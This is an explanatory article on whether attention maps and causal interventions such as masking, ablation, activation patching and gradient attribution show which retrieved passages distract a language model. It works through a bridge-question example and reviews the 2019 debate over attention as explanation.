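# Attention weights and causal interventions as evidence of what distracts a language model

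## What an attention map shows and what a causal claim requires

Attention is the operation that moves information from one place in a text to another inside a transformer, the kind of neural network behind nearly all current language models. A transformer treats text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token, small units called attention heads each assign attention weights, which sum to 1, to that token and the tokens before it. The weights are easy to extract and every token has one, so researchers often display them in an attention map, either as a heat map over the input or as totals for each passage.

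One use of these maps is to diagnose errors in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), where a search system places passages in the prompt and a language model uses them to answer a question. Suppose a user asks what year the Forth Road Bridge in Scotland opened, and the search system returns three passages. The gold passage, which contains the correct answer, gives the year as 1964. Another passage says that the railway bridge next to it opened in 1890. This passage is a hard distractor, meaning that it is on the topic of the question but does not contain the answer. The remaining passage, about bread ovens, is unrelated context, meaning that it shares neither topic nor entities with the question. The model answers "1890", and an engineer sees in the attention map that 70 percent of the attention is on the passage about bread ovens.

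The attention map doesn't show whether the text about ovens distracted the model, or whether filtering out such passages or pushing attention away from them would fix the problem, because it would look the same either way. Researchers have argued since 2019 over whether attention weights explain a model's predictions at all.

The pattern does appear in measurements. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Focus Directions Make Your Language Models Pay More Attention to Relevant Contexts*, gave a small open model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, questions with twenty documents each, only one of which (the gold passage) contained the answer. For every head, they summed the attention weights over each document's tokens and averaged the result over the tokens of the model's response. In the head that attended most to the gold passage overall, that passage received 0.290 on average when the model answered correctly,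 and the best-attended other document received 0.125. When the model answered wrongly, the gold passage received 0.106, the best-attended other document 0.202, and the nineteen other documents together 0.612. Zhu and colleagues conclude that distraction arises when heads like this one give too little attention to the relevant text. (They also changed the attention directly and found that accuracy changed, which is a different kind of evidence.) *When RAG Hurts* (2026) offers a similar diagnosis for models that answer questions about images. Attention to the image fell by 12.1 to 41.1 percent when retrieved text was added to the prompt, and the paper treats that shift as the underlying cause of the errors.

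Zhu and colleagues count a case as wrong only if the model answered correctly with the gold passage alone and then incorrectly with all twenty documents in the prompt. That comparison already establishes that the longer prompt made the difference. The attention weights add no proof of this, and they don't show which of the nineteen other documents caused the error. The 0.612 is also weaker evidence than it looks, because it averages about 0.032 for each of those nineteen documents, less than a third of what the gold passage received.

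### How an attention head works

At every token position the model keeps a running vector, the residual stream, to which each layer adds its output. A head works from these vectors. At the position where the model is about to produce its answer, the head multiplies the residual stream by a learned matrix to get a *query*, q. At each position j up to that point it multiplies the residual stream by a different learned matrix to get a *key*, kⱼ. The dot product of query and key measures how well the two match, and a function named softmax turns the scores into weights:

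αⱼ = exp(q·kⱼ / √d) / Σᵢ exp(q·kᵢ / √d)

Here d is the dimension of the query and key vectors. The exponential makes every weight positive, and the division makes the weights sum to 1. Attention weights are therefore relative, so a passage's share can rise because its own score rose or because other scores fell.

Content travels by a separate route. From each position the head also computes a *value*, and what it adds to the residual stream, its head output, is the weighted sum of the values:

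o = Σⱼ αⱼ W xⱼ

where xⱼ is the residual stream at position j (after some rescaling that can be ignored here) and W is the product of two more learned matrices, one that extracts the value and one that converts it back into the form of the residual stream. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, point out that these are two independent operations. Queries and keys settle how much of each position goes into the sum, and W settles what that position supplies. An attention map displays the α's. It leaves out W xⱼ altogether.

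What the head supplies matters for the answer only so far as it favours one candidate over another. After the last layer, the model compares the residual stream with a fixed direction for each token in its vocabulary, and the strength of the match is that token's raw score, or logit. Write u₁ for the direction of "1890" and u₂ for that of "1964", pretending that each year is a single token. The logit margin is the score of the wrong answer minus the score of the right one, and the model answers wrongly when it is positive. The head's direct part in it is

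o·(u₁ − u₂) = Σⱼ αⱼ cⱼ, with cⱼ = W xⱼ·(u₁ − u₂)

so cⱼ is the push that position j gives the margin per unit of attention. Scoring a head by multiplying its output with a candidate's direction in this way is direct logit attribution. Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Intrusion Pathway*, use it as well, and are careful to describe it as a measure of alignment and not of causal effect. It ignores whatever the later layers do with the head's output.

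### One head and three passages

This example assumes that the model consists of a single attention head and that each passage occupies a single position. The weights and pushes are invented.

| Passage | Attention weight | Push per unit of attention | Contribution to margin | Margin after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bread ovens (unrelated context) | 0.7 | +0.1 | +0.07 | +0.67 |
| Railway bridge (hard distractor) | 0.2 | +3 | +0.60 | −0.41 |
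| Road bridge (gold passage) | 0.1 | −4 | −0.40 | +0.74 |

The contributions add up to 0.27, so the model outputs "1890". Removing the bread ovens, which had 70 percent of the attention, raises the weights to 0.67 for the railway bridge and 0.33 for the road bridge, because the weights must still sum to 1. This raises the margin to 0.67, so the answer is still wrong, and by more than before. Removing the railway bridge instead changes the weights to 0.875 for the ovens and 0.125 for the road bridge. The margin drops to −0.41, and the model outputs "1964".

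There is a general rule in this arithmetic. If m is the margin with everything in place, removing passage j and rescaling the rest gives

new margin = (m − αⱼcⱼ) / (1 − αⱼ)

The denominator is positive, so removing a passage corrects a wrong answer exactly when the passage's contribution, its weight times its push, is larger than the whole margin. The margin here is 0.27, so removing the railway bridge passage, which contributes 0.60, corrects the answer, while removing the ovens passage, which contributes 0.07, does not.

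The same attention map can also occur when the heavily attended unrelated text is to blame for the wrong answer. If the weights stay the same but the ovens push by 0.6 per unit and the railway bridge by 1, the margin is 0.22 and the answer is wrong again. Removing the ovens now brings the margin to −0.67, which corrects the answer, while removing the railway bridge leaves it at about 0.03, which doesn't.

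Real heads vary in the same way. Cunningham and Muça Cirone define a token's contribution weight as the product of its attention weight, the length of its projected value (the W xⱼ above) relative to the length of the layer's attention output, and the cosine of the angle between those two vectors. The cosine is positive when the token reinforces the output and negative when it works against it. In Llama-3.1-8B, attention weight alone accounted for 5.5 percent of the variance in contribution weight across all tokens. Excluding the first token of each text, for reasons given below, raised the figure to 44.9 percent, and attention weight multiplied by the cosine reached 83.4 percent.

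They also checked the measure by ranking tokens in four ways, setting the projected values of the top-ranked tokens to zero in every layer, and recording how much worse the model became at predicting text. In all four models they tried, prediction suffered most when they zeroed the tokens with the highest contribution weights and least when they zeroed those with the highest raw attention. This is decent evidence that raw attention is the poorest of the four guides to a token's part in a layer's output. However, a token could contribute heavily to that output without changing the model's relative preference between 1890 and 1964.

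### Why a whole model is harder to read

Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers of 32 heads, so it produces 1,024 attention maps for every text. The 405B version produces 16,128. Researchers have to choose which maps to print or how to average them, and the choice matters a lot. In the model that Zhu and colleagues studied, only 37 of 672 heads gave the gold passage more than 0.1 of their attention on average. A plain average weights every head equally, however little it contributes. Feed-forward blocks (layers that transform each position separately) also change the residual stream between attention steps, so a later step can amplify or cancel what a head has added.

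A head's output also doesn't uniquely determine its attention weights. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu and colleagues, 2019) proves that once a text has a couple more tokens than the head's value vectors have dimensions, there are in general infinitely many sets of positive weights summing to 1 that give exactly the same head output. With that many tokens, some value vectors must be combinations of others, so weight can shift among them without changing the sum. The value vectors have 64 dimensions in BERT, the early transformer used in the paper, and RAG prompts are much longer than 64 tokens. The model's queries and keys still fix one set of weights on each run, but the proof undermines the idea that the model's answer depended on every detail of that set.

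#### Attention sinks

In most language models, the first token attracts a great deal of attention while supplying very little content. Researchers call such a position an attention sink. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, defines a sink by that mismatch, so high attention alone doesn't qualify. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) found that 99 percent of the heads in LLaMA3-8B gave the first token more than 0.3 of their attention on average, in texts of 64 tokens. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) used a much stricter threshold of 0.8, and 46 percent of the heads in Llama 3.1 8B and 78 percent in the 405B model still passed it.

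Attention sinks are usually explained by the softmax, whose weights must sum to 1 even when nothing in the text is worth attending to, so the surplus weight has to go to some token. Gu and colleagues tested this by training models of up to a billion parameters with a form of attention that lacks this constraint, and no sinks appeared. Barbero and colleagues describe a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token if it is an apostrophe. Otherwise the head attends to the first token, whose value vector is the shortest of all, and so adds almost nothing to the residual stream. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) reports that sink value vectors are typically a third to a tenth as long as others in the same head, and calls it a category error to treat the highest attention weights as one uniform signal of relevance.

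Cunningham and Muça Cirone found that the sink's value vector points slightly against those of the other tokens. As they shrank it towards zero in Llama-3.1-8B, the model's predictions got steadily worse. They read this as evidence that the sink cancels the small unwanted contributions that build up from many weakly attended tokens. So a model can rely on a position that takes most of the attention but carries hardly any content.

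Sinks distort RAG maps in a way that is easy to miss. A head might give 0.9 of its attention to the first token and 0.07, 0.02 and 0.01 to the ovens, the railway bridge and the road bridge. If an engineer drops the first token from the display and rescales the rest, the passages get 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. This is the same map as before, but in this head the three passages together move the margin by 0.027 instead of 0.27. The sink's share also depends on the passages themselves. *AttnComp* (2025) tracked 16 heads in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct while varying the documents in the prompt. Attention to the first token stayed fairly steady across documents from different depths of the search ranking, but rose substantially when the documents were random. In those heads, at least, wholly irrelevant text loses attention to the sink, which fits poorly with the idea that the bread ovens capture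 the model's attention. Hard distractors are different, and *The First Drop of Ink* (2026) bases its account of RAG errors on their ability to compete with the gold passage for attention.

#### Positions that hold more than their own words

An attention map labels each position with its input token, but by the middle layers the vector at that position also holds information from other tokens. Brunner and colleagues estimated how much in BERT by measuring how sensitive each position's vector was to small changes in each input token. A position's own token accounted for a median of 30.6 percent of the total sensitivity after the first of twelve layers, 14.4 percent after the sixth, and 10.7 percent after the last. In the last two layers, 30 percent of positions were more sensitive to some other token than to their own.

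Even after this mixing, a simple linear map could still recover the right input token from 93 percent of the final vectors. BERT lets tokens attend forwards as well as backwards, so the exact figures may not carry over to models that generate text. But the mixing results from stacking attention layers, so it happens in those models too.

In a RAG prompt, information from a passage can therefore reach the answer through other tokens. Barbero and colleagues give a bound on how strongly one token can affect another by the last layer. The bound is a sum over all the chains of positions connecting the two tokens, and each chain contributes roughly the product of the attention weights along it. Suppose the answer position places 0.05 of its attention on the railway passage and 0.6 on the question, and that in an earlier layer the question tokens placed 0.5 of their attention on the railway passage.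 The direct link then has weight 0.05, and the path through the question has weight 0.3, but a map of the later layer shows attention mostly on the question. Passage order also matters, since every passage after the first can pick up content from those before it. Attention to the tokens of the gold passage is then partly attention to whatever came earlier in the prompt. Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, made this one of their main objections to attention as explanation, because the weights describe one point in the computation, over representations that may already include information from other inputs.

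### Three causal questions

When somebody says that a passage "distracted" a model, the claim can mean at least three things, and each needs its own experiment.

We can test whether a passage caused the answer by deleting or replacing it, keeping the rest of the prompt the same, and running the model again. The result always depends on what, if anything, replaces the passage. For example, deleting a passage about a railway bridge might change the answer, while replacing it with one about another Victorian bridge might not. The experiment doesn't require access to the model's internals, but it also doesn't show how the passage affected the answer inside the model.

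The direct-reading question is whether the passage's effect on the answer came through attention from the answer position to the passage. To test this, the experimenter keeps the passage in the prompt but blocks the answer position from attending to it. If the answer stays the same, the passage may still have affected it through other positions that took up its content earlier.

The component question is which heads or layers carried the effect. Answering it requires changing those components' outputs, and the answer identifies parts of the model, not parts of the prompt. In the one-head example, silencing the head removes the whole margin. This shows that the head matters, but not whether "ovens" or "railway bridge" caused the effect.

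The engineer wants to draw a conclusion about the passage from an attention map, which bears on direct reading but doesn't test it. Kukreja and colleagues provide a case in which the three questions have different answers. Their models complete sentences such as "The capital of Germany is", with or without an unrelated statement in front. In their running example, adding "Computers are useful" lowers the logit of "Berlin" by 1.1, so the passage does harm even though it names no rival capital. They then blocked attention from the final position to the unrelated text in all the heads in a middle block of layers. Across five models, and with both short and long unrelated texts, this raised the correct answer's logit by at most 0.17. Finally, they left the unrelated text in place and replaced the same heads' outputs at the final position with the outputs those heads produce when the text is absent.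 This restored between 41 and 90 percent of the loss. An attention map of those heads would have been a poor guide to what went wrong, because the heads accounted for much of the loss but their direct attention to the unrelated text accounted for little of it.

### The methods in brief

Experimenters use *attention masking* to test the effect of direct reading. They set the query–key scores for the chosen pairs of positions to minus infinity before the softmax, the same method used to stop a token from attending to later ones. The blocked weights become zero, and the remaining positions share the freed attention in proportion to their existing weights. This is equivalent to removing the passage in a one-head model, but not in a deep model, where other positions have still read the passage.

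*Ablation* removes a component's contribution and measures the change in the answer. The simplest way to ablate a head is to multiply its output by zero, as in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026); another is to substitute the head's average output over many texts. One can also zero the contribution of a single passage within a head. This leaves the attention on the other passages unchanged, whereas masking redistributes the removed passage's attention among them. In the example, zeroing the ovens passage lowers the margin from 0.27 to 0.20, while masking it raises the margin to 0.67.

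*Activation patching* copies an internal value, such as a head output, from a run on one prompt into a run on another. Kukreja and colleagues used patching when they replaced head outputs. Patching can be done in two directions, and *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) uses both. It puts head outputs from an altered run into a clean one to test whether a behaviour appears, and outputs from the clean run into the altered one to test whether the behaviour goes away. An advantage of patching is that the model does produce the inserted value on some prompt, whereas it often never produces zero. However, patching needs a well-matched second prompt, and it can give a different result from ablation for the same head.

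*Gradient attribution* calculates, without changing anything in the model, how much the answer's score would change if an input changed very slightly. Bastings and Filippova distinguish two measures of this kind. The gradient with respect to a word's input vector measures sensitivity, or how much a change to that vector *would* matter. Multiplying the gradient by the vector itself estimates saliency, or how much the word contributed to this prediction. A refinement called integrated gradients averages the gradient over a series of steps from a blank input to the real one, because the gradient at the real input may be close to zero even for a word that matters. Bastings and Filippova recommend such methods over attention for finding the important words, since a gradient accounts for the entire path from input to answer and takes only one forward and one backward pass to compute.

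The same calculus applies to the attention scores in the one-head example. Increasing a passage's score (after the division by √d) changes the margin at a rate of αⱼ(cⱼ − m), which is −0.12 for the ovens, +0.55 for the railway bridge and −0.43 for the road bridge. The signs match the removal results, and the negative rate for the ovens means that a little more attention to them would have helped. But a gradient describes small changes, so it may not predict the effect of deleting a passage, which is a large change.

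## The 2019 dispute over attention as explanation

The dispute began with models similar to the one-head example. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) worked mainly with a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that reads a text word by word in both directions and produces a vector for each word, called its hidden state. One attention layer computes a weighted sum of the hidden states, and an output layer turns the sum into a prediction. Researchers commonly displayed the weights as a heat map over the words and took the most heavily weighted words as the reason for the prediction.

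Jain and Wallace argued that if this reading is right, the weights should agree with other measures of which words matter, and changing the weights should change the prediction. They tested both claims on film reviews, tweets, news stories, hospital discharge summaries, questions about CNN articles and very short stories, and pairs of sentences where the model must judge whether one follows from the other.

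### Agreement with other measures

In "Attention is not Explanation", Jain and Wallace ranked the words in each text by attention weight and compared the result with two other rankings. One used the gradient of the prediction with respect to each word, with the attention weights held fixed. The other used the change in the prediction when that word was left out. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated.

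| Task | Attention and gradient, BiLSTM | Attention and leaving a word out, BiLSTM | Attention and gradient, simpler model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative film reviews (IMDB) | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| Baseball posts (20 Newsgroups) | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| Discharge summaries with diabetes | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.68 |
| Questions about CNN articles | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| Short stories, two facts needed (bAbI) | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.84 |

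Across all the tasks, the average correlation between the BiLSTM's attention weights and gradients ranged from 0.08 to 0.47, and between its attention weights and the effect of leaving a word out from 0.05 to 0.44. The last column shows that attention agrees with the gradient much better in a simpler model, where each word's vector depends on that word alone. Jain and Wallace suspect that the BiLSTM's weaker agreement comes from mixing, as in the later layers of a transformer, because its hidden states may hold information from the whole text.

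Low correlations could instead arise because a long text contains hundreds of irrelevant words whose order in any ranking is close to arbitrary. Jain and Wallace reply that this noise should also reduce the agreement between gradients and leaving a word out. On every task but the sentence pairs, those two measures agreed with each other better than attention agreed with leaving a word out, by more than 0.2 on average. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) recounts a later objection from Neely and colleagues, who pointed out in 2021 that a test of agreement assumes one of the measures is nearly ideal, and who found little correlation among a range of such measures. So the low correlations alone can't show that attention is the measure at fault. The contrast between the two models is harder to dismiss, because attention was compared with the gradient in both and agreed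 with it once the mixing was removed.

### Different weights, same prediction

To test the second expectation, Jain and Wallace kept the hidden states fixed and changed only the weights. They first shuffled the weights among the words a hundred times for each text and took the median change in the prediction. For many texts with one very large weight, the prediction barely changed.

Then they searched for *adversarial attention*, meaning weights that differ as much as possible from the model's own while the prediction stays almost the same. They let the prediction shift by up to 0.01 in classification and 0.05 in question answering. They measured the distance between two sets of weights with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which runs from 0 for identical weights to about 0.69 for weights that don't overlap. For many texts, the search found weights whose distance from the model's own was close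 to that maximum.

Jain and Wallace's main example is a negative film review containing the phrase "what a waste of time". The model assigns a probability of 0.01 to the review being positive and attends heavily to "waste". With adversarial weights that fall on "was", the output is still 0.01, and shuffling the weights changes it by a median of 0.006. They argue that "waste" and "was" can't both be responsible for the output, so highlighting either is misleading. The clearest exception is the diabetes task. When the model predicts that a patient has diabetes, changing the weights changes the prediction a lot, probably because a few words are almost enough to make the diagnosis.

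The arithmetic of the one-head example explains why the search succeeds so often. The model's raw score is again a sum of weights times pushes, Σⱼ αⱼcⱼ, where cⱼ is now the push from the hidden state of word j. If the BiLSTM has spread information about the review's sentiment over all the hidden states, the pushes are nearly equal and any weights give nearly the same score. Even when the pushes differ, many sets of weights can give the same score. The average IMDB review has 179 words. Because the weights must sum to 1, 178 of them can vary freely, and keeping the score constant removes only one more degree of freedom. In the bridge example, weights of 0 for the ovens, 0.61 for the railway bridge and 0.39 for the road bridge give the same margin of 0.27 as the original weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1.

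### What an alternative pattern proves

So two attention maps for the bridge question produce the same answer, and in one of them the ovens get no attention. *Attention is not not Explanation* (Wiegreffe and Pinter, 2019) gives two reasons not to conclude from this that the original map explained nothing.

Wiegreffe and Pinter objected that Jain and Wallace had detached the attention weights from the part of the model that computes them. Jain and Wallace searched for new weights for each text separately, and nobody had shown that any trained model would produce those weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that "existence does not entail exclusivity": researchers offer attention as one possible explanation of a prediction, and finding another doesn't refute it.

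The second point seems logically right. Suppose a review contains both "waste" and "dreadful", and either word would have been enough for a negative verdict. The model may well have relied on "waste", and finding different weights that would have reached the same verdict through "dreadful" is not evidence against that. It does show that the prediction didn't require the original weights. Jain and Wallace concede some of this. They acknowledge that the model may be unlikely to compute the adversarial weights and that a prediction may have several explanations, though they think a model should then highlight all of them.

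In the "waste" example, the BiLSTM's hidden state at "was" may contain information about "waste", so the two attention patterns may draw on the same word. This weakens the claim that they are rival explanations. But the heat map would still mislead readers, because someone who sees "was" highlighted would not guess that the information came from "waste".

#### Faithful and plausible explanations

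Part of the disagreement was about what an explanation is for. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two properties that people often confuse. An explanation is *plausible* if it convinces a human reader and *faithful* if it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction, and it can have either property without the other. They consider it dangerous to confuse the two, and suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when the explanation has legal consequences.

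Wiegreffe and Pinter point out that if an explanation only has to be plausible, it doesn't matter that other explanations exist. The proper test is then to ask people, which Jain and Wallace hadn't done. If the explanation has to show which words were responsible for the prediction, Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that Jain and Wallace's demand makes sense. When a model can produce very different attention for the same prediction, attention doesn't reveal how the input led to the output.

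An engineer repairing a RAG system needs a faithful explanation. The map with 70 percent on bread ovens is highly plausible, because it is easy to believe that irrelevant text distracts a model, but in the first version of the bridge example it would lead the engineer to remove the wrong text. People can even produce misleading maps on purpose. Bastings and Filippova describe a method by Pruthi and colleagues (2020) that lowers the attention on chosen words while the model demonstrably keeps using them.

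### Wiegreffe and Pinter's four tests

Wiegreffe and Pinter found Jain and Wallace's correlation results convincing and did not retest them. Their own experiments address the alternative attention weights, using the same BiLSTM design on the six binary classification tasks that were still available.

Wiegreffe and Pinter first tested whether the models needed attention at all by retraining each one with *uniform weights*, so that every hidden state counted equally. On two news tasks, the F1 score (which combines precision and recall, where 1 is perfect) barely fell, from 0.964 to 0.960 and from 0.942 to 0.934. They dropped both tasks, arguing that attention can't explain anything in a model that doesn't need it. That is a fair criticism of Jain and Wallace's choice of tasks. Among the four remaining tasks, the loss was substantial for diabetes but only 0.009 for short film reviews.

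The next test compared eight models that differed only in their random seeds, to measure how much attention weights vary by chance. The weights were surprisingly stable for the short film reviews but varied a great deal for the records of patients without diabetes, so finding a very different pattern for those records is weaker evidence than it seemed.

The *diagnostic model* replaces the BiLSTM with a network that processes each word on its own, and applies fixed weights to that network's outputs. If the BiLSTM's weights mark the words that matter, this simpler network should do well with them. The table compares its F1 scores under four sources of weights with the original BiLSTM's scores.

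| Task | BiLSTM, own attention | BiLSTM, uniform | Diagnostic, uniform | Diagnostic, own weights | Diagnostic, BiLSTM's weights | Diagnostic, adversary's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.404 | 0.699 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.873 | 0.920 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| Short film reviews (SST) | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.812 | 0.817 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
| Long film reviews (IMDB) | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.863 | 0.888 | 0.905 | 0.700 |

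On all four tasks the BiLSTM's weights worked better than those the simpler network learned for itself. They are clearly not arbitrary.

The last column comes from the fourth test, *end-to-end adversarial training*, which answers their own complaint about detached weights. They trained a complete second model to match the original's predictions while moving its attention as far away as possible. The training loss for each text was

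(difference in predictions) − λ × (difference in attention)

and raising λ made the model care more about having different attention. One set of parameters now had to produce the alternative weights for every text. This was harder, but it often worked. On the long film reviews, a second model reached a divergence of 0.615 out of a possible 0.69 with an F1 of 0.905, as good as the original. On diabetes, a divergence of 0.409 cost nothing, but at 0.646 the F1 fell to 0.690, which is worse than with uniform weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that Jain and Wallace had considerably exaggerated how easily one can manipulate attention, while confirming that alternatives exist. They also stress that the adversary's weights usually made poor guides for the diagnostic model, with anemia as the exception.

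It isn't clear how much the diagnostic result helps the case for attention. The test shows that the weights pick out words that are informative about the right label, which Wiegreffe and Pinter describe as a kind of importance that doesn't depend on the model. Somebody investigating a wrong answer needs to know what this particular model used. Neither paper's adversarial experiment isolates what the original model's prediction depended on. Jain and Wallace kept the original model but gave it weights that it might never compute. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a model that does compute its weights, but it has different hidden states from the original and may have learned to solve the task differently.

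### Erasing the weights

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, addressed that question more directly. In trained classifiers with five or ten classes, they set selected attention weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to 1, and reran only the output layer. This leaves the hidden states unchanged, so it tests only whether attention identifies the hidden states that matter to the output, regardless of where their content came from.

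Serrano and Smith first erased the item with the highest attention weight and, separately, one picked at random. The top item nearly always had the larger effect, and the exceptions were mostly near ties. But in many cases the two effects were almost the same, even when the weights differed by 0.4. In models whose final layer attends to whole sentences, neither erasure changed the label for between 84 and 90 percent of documents, depending on the dataset. They found this surprising, since most of those documents had ten sentences or fewer.

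Like the one-head example, these classifiers have a linear output layer, so the same removal rule applies, and a label changes only if the erased item contributes more than the whole margin over some other label. Suppose five sentences each have a weight of 0.2 and each push the margin by 1 before weighting. Each then contributes 0.2, for a total margin of 1. Erasing one leaves 0.8, and rescaling the remaining weights to sum to 1 gives 0.8/0.8, so the margin is still 1. The five sentences together produce the entire margin, but erasing any one of them has no effect. An unchanged label after one erasure is therefore weak evidence that the erased item did nothing.

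Serrano and Smith avoided this problem by erasing items cumulatively from the top of a ranking until the label changed. A good ranking should need few erasures. They compared ranking by attention with a random order, with ranking by the gradient of the decision with respect to each weight (roughly the push cⱼ), and with ranking by that gradient multiplied by the weight (roughly the contribution αⱼcⱼ). Attention often beat the random order but did much worse than the other two. In every model whose hidden states mixed in information from other words, the gradient ranking needed fewer erasures than attention at least 1.6 times as often as it needed more.

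Serrano and Smith also varied how much the model mixed information between words before the attention layer. When each vector could draw only on the two neighbouring words on either side, single-layer models changed their label after far fewer erasures than with a recurrent network. With no mixing, attention did about as well as the gradient or better. This matches the pattern in Jain and Wallace's correlations. The dispute's most useful finding for later models is that attention weights are a reasonable guide to the input when each position holds only its own word, and become less reliable as positions take up content from elsewhere.

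### The case for saliency methods

By 2020 Bastings and Filippova thought the field was asking the wrong question. Most of the papers aimed, often without saying so, to find the input words that mattered most to a prediction. The intended user was a developer, who needs faithfulness and has little use for plausibility. Input saliency methods, such as gradients or leaving words out, are designed for this purpose. Researchers were even grading attention by its agreement with gradients, and Bastings and Filippova asked why they didn't just use the gradients.

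This is hard to dispute if the goal is the one they name. They allow that attention may suit other goals, and mention a study in which people completed a task faster when they could see attention trained for that purpose. They also admit that saliency methods have problems. Leaving out a word produces a text unlike anything in the training data, so the prediction may change because the text is odd rather than because the word was important. Gradient maps can also be plausible without being faithful. Chaszczewicz describes an experiment in which Adebayo and colleagues (2018) trained some image classifiers on random labels. Many gradient methods still produced sensible-looking maps for these classifiers, and only two methods fully passed the checks. Even accurate scores for individual words show little about how the words worked together.

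### Corrections that keep attention

Other researchers kept the attention weights and tried to add what they leave out, such as the content that attention moves. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) proposes measuring the length of the weighted, transformed vector, written here as ‖αⱼWxⱼ‖, instead of αⱼ alone. This value-norm weighting handles attention sinks well, since a large weight on a very short vector gives a small result. But a length has no sign, so the norm would rate both bridges as important without showing that the railway bridge pushes towards 1890 and the road bridge pushes against it. The contribution weights of Cunningham and Muça Cirone add a sign relative to the layer's output, though still not relative to the two candidate answers.

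The other omission is everything that happened in earlier layers. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, offered two ways to trace attention back to the input. *Attention rollout* averages the heads in each layer and then mixes the resulting matrix A with the identity matrix I, to represent the residual stream carrying each position's content forward unchanged:

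Â = 0.5 A + 0.5 I

Multiplying these matrices across the layers gives a score for each pair of output position and input token. In the two-layer example above, the direct link from the answer position to the railway passage has a weight of 0.05, and the two steps through the question have weights of 0.6 and 0.5. Suppose also that in the first layer the railway passage attends only to itself and the answer position gives the passage no weight. Rollout then gives the direct route 0.025 × 1 = 0.025 and the route through the question 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.075, or three quarters of the passage's total score.

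*Attention flow* treats the same network as a system of pipes whose capacities are the attention weights, and computes the largest flow from the answer back to each token. A route carries only as much as its narrowest pipe allows, so the route through the question counts for 0.25. Flow's computation grows with the fourth power of the text's length, while rollout's grows with the square, so flow is impractical for long prompts.

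According to the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), tracing attention in this way correlates better with gradient and ablation scores than raw attention does. But rollout still leaves out the value vectors and takes a plain average of the heads. It also gives the same scores whichever class the model predicts, as *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) notes for image models. For the bridge question, this means that rollout can't separate support for 1890 from support for 1964. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) specifies that its term "influence" refers only to what the rollout matrices encode, not to how the model's hidden states develop.

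Rollout did poorly when *AtMan* (2023) adapted it to a generative model. On SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, rollout reached a mean average precision of 23.1, against 73.7 for the paper's own method, which changes attention and records the effect on the output. The comparison is a little unfair because Abnar and Zuidema designed rollout for models that classify text, but it is still relevant to RAG systems, which use generative models.

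### From classifiers to models that read retrieved passages

Surveys, including *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), still describe the dispute as unsettled. The numbers from 2019 don't carry over to current language models, which have hundreds or thousands of heads and can answer with any word in their vocabulary. Serrano and Smith warned that in a task with so many possible outputs, almost any change might alter the answer, so a changed answer would be too coarse a signal.

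The choice of task matters too. Bastings and Filippova cite Vashishth and colleagues (2019), who argue that attention matters little when a model classifies a single text and much more when it has to relate two texts, as in translation. RAG is of the second kind, because the model relates a question to passages. Jain and Wallace's closest equivalent was the set of questions about CNN articles. Wiegreffe and Pinter observe that shuffling the weights disturbed the predictions far more on this task than on the others, so the model did depend on where its attention went. Yet the correlation between attention weights and the effect of leaving a word out was only 0.16, among the lowest of all the tasks, which suggests that attention can be essential to a model's answer and still be a poor guide to which words mattered most.

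Wiegreffe and Pinter noticed that in the question-answering examples, the adversarial weights tended to move to another occurrence of the correct word. In one story, John and Sandra both travel to the garden, and the question is where Sandra is. Moving the attention from "garden" in the sentence about Sandra to "garden" in the sentence about John changed the output by just 0.003. Retrieved passages also often repeat the same names and dates, so a model could take the right word from a passage that doesn't support the answer.

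Recent work on generative models has mostly moved from asking about attention in general to looking for heads whose attention is informative. *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering* (2025) identified the components that a model uses to copy an answer out of a passage. These include a few heads that attend mainly to the words of the answer, and using the attention of just one of them to trace answers to their source gave strong results. This is encouraging for questions whose answer appears word for word in the prompt.

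Copying is the easy case, because the head promotes the same word it reads. Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, studied questions whose answer depends on the meaning of a sentence hidden in a long text, where a head may attend to "Eiffel Tower" and promote the name "Yuki". They scored heads by how much they directly add to the correct answer's logit from that sentence, compared with the rest of the text. They then disabled the 50 top-ranked heads by replacing each head's query with an average one. In Qwen3-8B, the overlap between the generated and correct answers fell from 0.401 to zero. When they instead chose heads by an older method, which rewards attending to the word the model outputs, the overlap fell only to 0.292.

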